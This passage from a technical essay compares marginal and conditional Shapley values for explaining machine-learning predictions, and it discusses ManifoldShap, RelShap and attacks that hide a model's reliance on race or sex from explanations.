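Two further objections are weaker. Sundararajan and Najmi report that conditional values violate linearity, but in their example they explain each of two functions using only the feature it depends on, and the sum using both features. If both features are players throughout, $v(S)$ is linear in $f$, and so are the Shapley values. They also show that if none of the individual's feature values occurs elsewhere in the data, averaging over exact matches gives every feature the same credit. This is a serious problem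 for exact matching with continuous features, but smoothing, regression and the other estimators are designed to avoid it.

The experiments by Janzing and colleagues don't settle the matter either. They explained linear models with simulated Gaussian features and with smartphone sensor data, and marginal values came closer than conditional ones to the answer they defined as correct. But for a linear model, that answer is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so conditional values could match it only where the two definitions agree.

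### The case for conditional values

Marginal sampling can pair a 20-year-old French driver with a bonus level that takes ten years to earn. Jullum and colleagues argue that a model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance, since the training data contained nothing like them. In their view, marginal values remain popular because they are simpler to compute and the software is convenient.

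*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (the set of feature combinations that can really occur) makes the fullest case for conditional values. One experiment used 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each, and 1% of the points were outliers. In an ordinary point, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five were readings of the opposite value, so a good explanation should give those five the largest Shapley values. The model identified every outlier correctly, but marginal values failed to pick out the five features in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. Conditional values failed far less often, because marginal sampling had created new outliers by mixing features from points with different hidden values.

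A supporter of marginal values could answer that the model does respond to those mixed rows that way. This matters to a developer debugging the model, or if data-entry errors might feed it impossible rows. It is less useful for explaining why the model flagged a particular real outlier.

Marginal Shapley values can also mislead when averaged over many people. The paper defines a global Shapley value as the part of a model's accuracy that comes from one feature. Its example has two correlated binary features, which could represent disease severity and treatment intensity. Treatment intensity gets a negative marginal value, as if the model would be more accurate without it, because marginal sampling gives too much weight to intense treatment of mild cases, which is rare in the data. The conditional value of the same feature is positive.

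The dependence on impossible rows also lets developers hide what a model does. In the same paper, the researchers trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its global marginal value for sex was zero, while the conditional values hardly changed.

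That marginal value of zero is correct if the question is whether the new network responds to the sex column, which it no longer does. But its predictions can still differ between men and women, because other columns in the census data record who is a husband and who is a wife and can stand in for sex.

That defence of marginal values does not apply to an attack that Slack and colleagues devised in 2020. As Taufiq and colleagues describe it, the attacker builds a model that uses only race to make predictions for real people but switches to harmless columns when it detects artificial rows. Marginal values can then give race no credit, although race decides every real prediction. Exact conditional values are immune to this attack, but Gaussian estimates of them may not be.

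### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values are right in general. They describe marginal values as true to the model because they credit only the features the model uses, and conditional values as true to the data because they account for the correlations between features.

Their example for marginal values is a bank that has to tell rejected applicants what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. For each applicant they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

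That result was close to guaranteed, because the marginal value of a feature in a logistic regression is defined as exactly the change in log-odds from moving that feature to its average. The test also treats every feature as changeable, but applicants can't lower their age. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing each applicant with a single reference person who has the same values for the unchangeable features, so these features get no credit.

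The example in favour of conditional values is a search for the genes that determine how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. The model is only a tool for finding these genes, and many different models might fit equally well. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response from them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because a dropped gene still received credit through correlated genes that the lasso kept.

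With an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, marginal values also reflected the correlations better. So a biologist who can choose the model may not need conditional values.

Chen and colleagues also give a reason to credit features the model doesn't use. They predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit under the conditional expectation, although the model didn't use it. The same approach could reveal that a model depends on a protected characteristic through other columns. They concede that checking correlations directly would also work.

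An auditor should therefore compute both values. In the region example, a marginal value of 0 and a conditional value of 3.33 indicate that the model doesn't use the region but that its predictions vary with it. After an attack like the one by Slack and colleagues, however, the marginal value of 0 would be misleading, so the auditor also needs to check how the predictions change when race changes and the row stays realistic.

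The distinction is now standard. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal values for debugging and conditional values for measuring how well features predict the output. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both for four prediction tasks based on US census data. It uses the SHAP library's linear explainer, whose conditional mode makes the Gaussian assumption, so a difference between the two sets of values could reflect estimation error as well as the choice of target.

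*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a simpler rule, which is to use marginal values for sparse models and conditional values for models with highly correlated inputs. This rule isn't enough for the leukaemia example, where the lasso was sparse and its inputs were correlated. Both parts of the rule apply there, so the choice can only be made from the purpose of the analysis.

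### Doubts about both

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values of either kind generally don't give people what they expect from an explanation, and advises against using them outside narrow settings. Chen and colleagues answer that having two versions isn't a flaw if each suits a different purpose.

Matching the value to the purpose doesn't remove every ambiguity, though. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove that conditional Shapley values can't distinguish features that duplicate each other from features that work only in combination. In the region example, either feature alone reveals the prediction, and each gets 3.33. A second model has two independent binary features, each equal to 1 with probability 0.577, and predicts 10 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Its average prediction is also 3.33, and when both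 features are 1, each gets 3.33, although neither alone reveals the prediction. Marginal values distinguish the two cases, because they are 0 and 6.67 in the first and 3.33 each in the second.

Enouen and Liu propose fitting a model that adds up one curve per feature, and being wary of Shapley values if it can't match the original model's accuracy. This check should reveal features that interact, but it won't reveal duplicates, because the model $10B$ is already such a sum.

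### Marginal values without the implausible rows

Taufiq and colleagues try to keep the causal reading of marginal values while ignoring the model's behaviour on unrealistic data. Their ManifoldShap draws the unknown features as marginal sampling does, but keeps only the completed rows that fall in an allowed set $Z$:

$$v_Z(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr].$$

In practice, a classifier trained to recognise realistic rows can stand in for $Z$. The same classifier works for every coalition, so there is no need to model a separate conditional distribution for each.

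The method guarantees that if two models differ by at most $\delta$ on $Z$, their values of $v_Z(S)$ differ by at most $\delta$ for every $S$, however much the models disagree elsewhere. Changing a model only outside $Z$ therefore can't hide its behaviour on $Z$. Conditional values lack this guarantee if $Z$ leaves out some real people, because they average over those people too.

The method gives up the guarantee of zero credit for unused features. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero if $Z$ restricts each feature separately, but a rule linking two features breaks that condition. In the region example, the allowed combinations are region b with $B=1$, and regions a and c with $B=0$. Knowing either the region or $B$ then fixes the prediction at 10, so the region gets 3.33, the same as its conditional value. Taufiq and colleagues defend such credit by arguing that a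 model can be rewritten to use the feature without changing any prediction in $Z$.

In the two-feature insurance example, by contrast, all six combinations of car and region occur. If $Z$ includes them all, the city driver with a sports car gets the marginal values, 64 for the car and 36 for the region. But if $Z$ keeps only the four most common combinations, which cover 90% of drivers, the values become 92 and 12. Their sum changes because the average prediction within $Z$ is lower. With categorical data, a small change in the cut-off can remove a whole combination.

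Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only the first. The unused feature received the larger Shapley value for none of the 500 points with marginal values, 4% with ManifoldShap, and more than 30% with conditional values. They then altered the model outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. The second feature now received the larger value for more than half of the points with marginal values, but for only about 10% with ManifoldShap.

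They also repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues on records of 6,172 criminal defendants and on crime data for US communities, changing only the harmless columns, which they made correlate with race. Marginal and conditional values both ranked those columns first more often than they ranked race first. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most points and never ranked the harmless columns first.

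In these tests, Taufiq and colleagues use the unaltered model's marginal values as the truth and add correlation to expose the weakness of conditional values. The tests are good evidence that ManifoldShap resists manipulation, but they can't show that conditional values are wrong for someone who wants to know what a feature reveals. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the choice of $Z$, and that ManifoldShap moves further from marginal values when realistic rows are a small part of all possible ones. This is often the case in data with many related categorical columns.

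### Enforcing known relations between columns

Some impossible rows break exact rules, which software can check without estimating what is realistic. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, a paper from August 2026, use the rules of the database from which the training table came. They consider three kinds:

- A functional dependency means that one column determines another, as an applicant's age determines whether the life-stage column reads young, middle or older.
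- A domain rule limits the values of one column given another, such as the currencies that can occur in a region.
- A denial constraint forbids certain combinations, such as two dummies of the same feature both being 1.

RelShap gets these rules from the database's definition, the query that produced the table and the data. It then draws unknown values as marginal sampling does, but only allows completions that obey the rules. For example, if the age is 35, the life stage has to be "middle". RelShap can also trace a row back to the original tables, so if only one applicant is 35, the age also determines the employment status and total transactions.

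No completed row can break a listed rule, so the model's behaviour on rows that break one can't affect the explanation. For one-hot columns, this prevents rows with two categories. But each dummy remains a separate player, so users still have to group them.

To test the method, Lee and colleagues built a model that predicts 1 for people over 50 and 0 for everyone else, but adds an arbitrary amount whenever age and life stage contradict each other. No real person triggers this addition. The table shows the share of coalitions in which age and life stage contradicted each other.

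| Method | Coalitions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional values, estimated | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

RelShap always gave age more credit than life stage. The other methods sometimes ranked life stage first, and KernelSHAP did so more often as the arbitrary amount grew. The 4.8% for conditional values is purely estimation error.

The test's design also favors RelShap, because the model uses age, which determines life stage. If the model used only life stage, knowing the age would determine the prediction just as well as knowing the life stage, and RelShap would give the two equal credit. The same happens in the region example. Region b and $B=1$ imply each other, so by RelShap's definition the region gets 3.33, as it does with conditional values. Readers who object to that number in conditional values have the same reason to object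 to it in RelShap.

On data from nine sources, coalitions often broke the rules. Where there were no domain or denial rules, 64% to 74% of coalitions broke at least one functional dependency, depending on how the software sampled them. Enforcing the rules replaced roughly one of the three top-ranked features on average. However, the average change clearly exceeded Lee and colleagues' benchmark for random variation only when they combined functional dependencies with domain and denial rules, and was close to the benchmark in the other configurations. Because the true values are unknown, these results can't show that the new rankings are better, and Lee and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find them more useful.

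The rules can be wrong. In a small table where every driver has a different age, age appears to determine every other column, and enforcing that rule would make age look as informative as the whole row. RelShap lets users inspect the rules before applying them, which is essential for any rule that comes from the data alone.

RelShap also does not account for ordinary correlation. Sports cars are more common in the city, but no rule forbids them in the countryside, so RelShap gives the city driver in the insurance example the marginal values of 64 and 36. Computing the conditional values of 60 and 40 still requires estimating how often each combination occurs.
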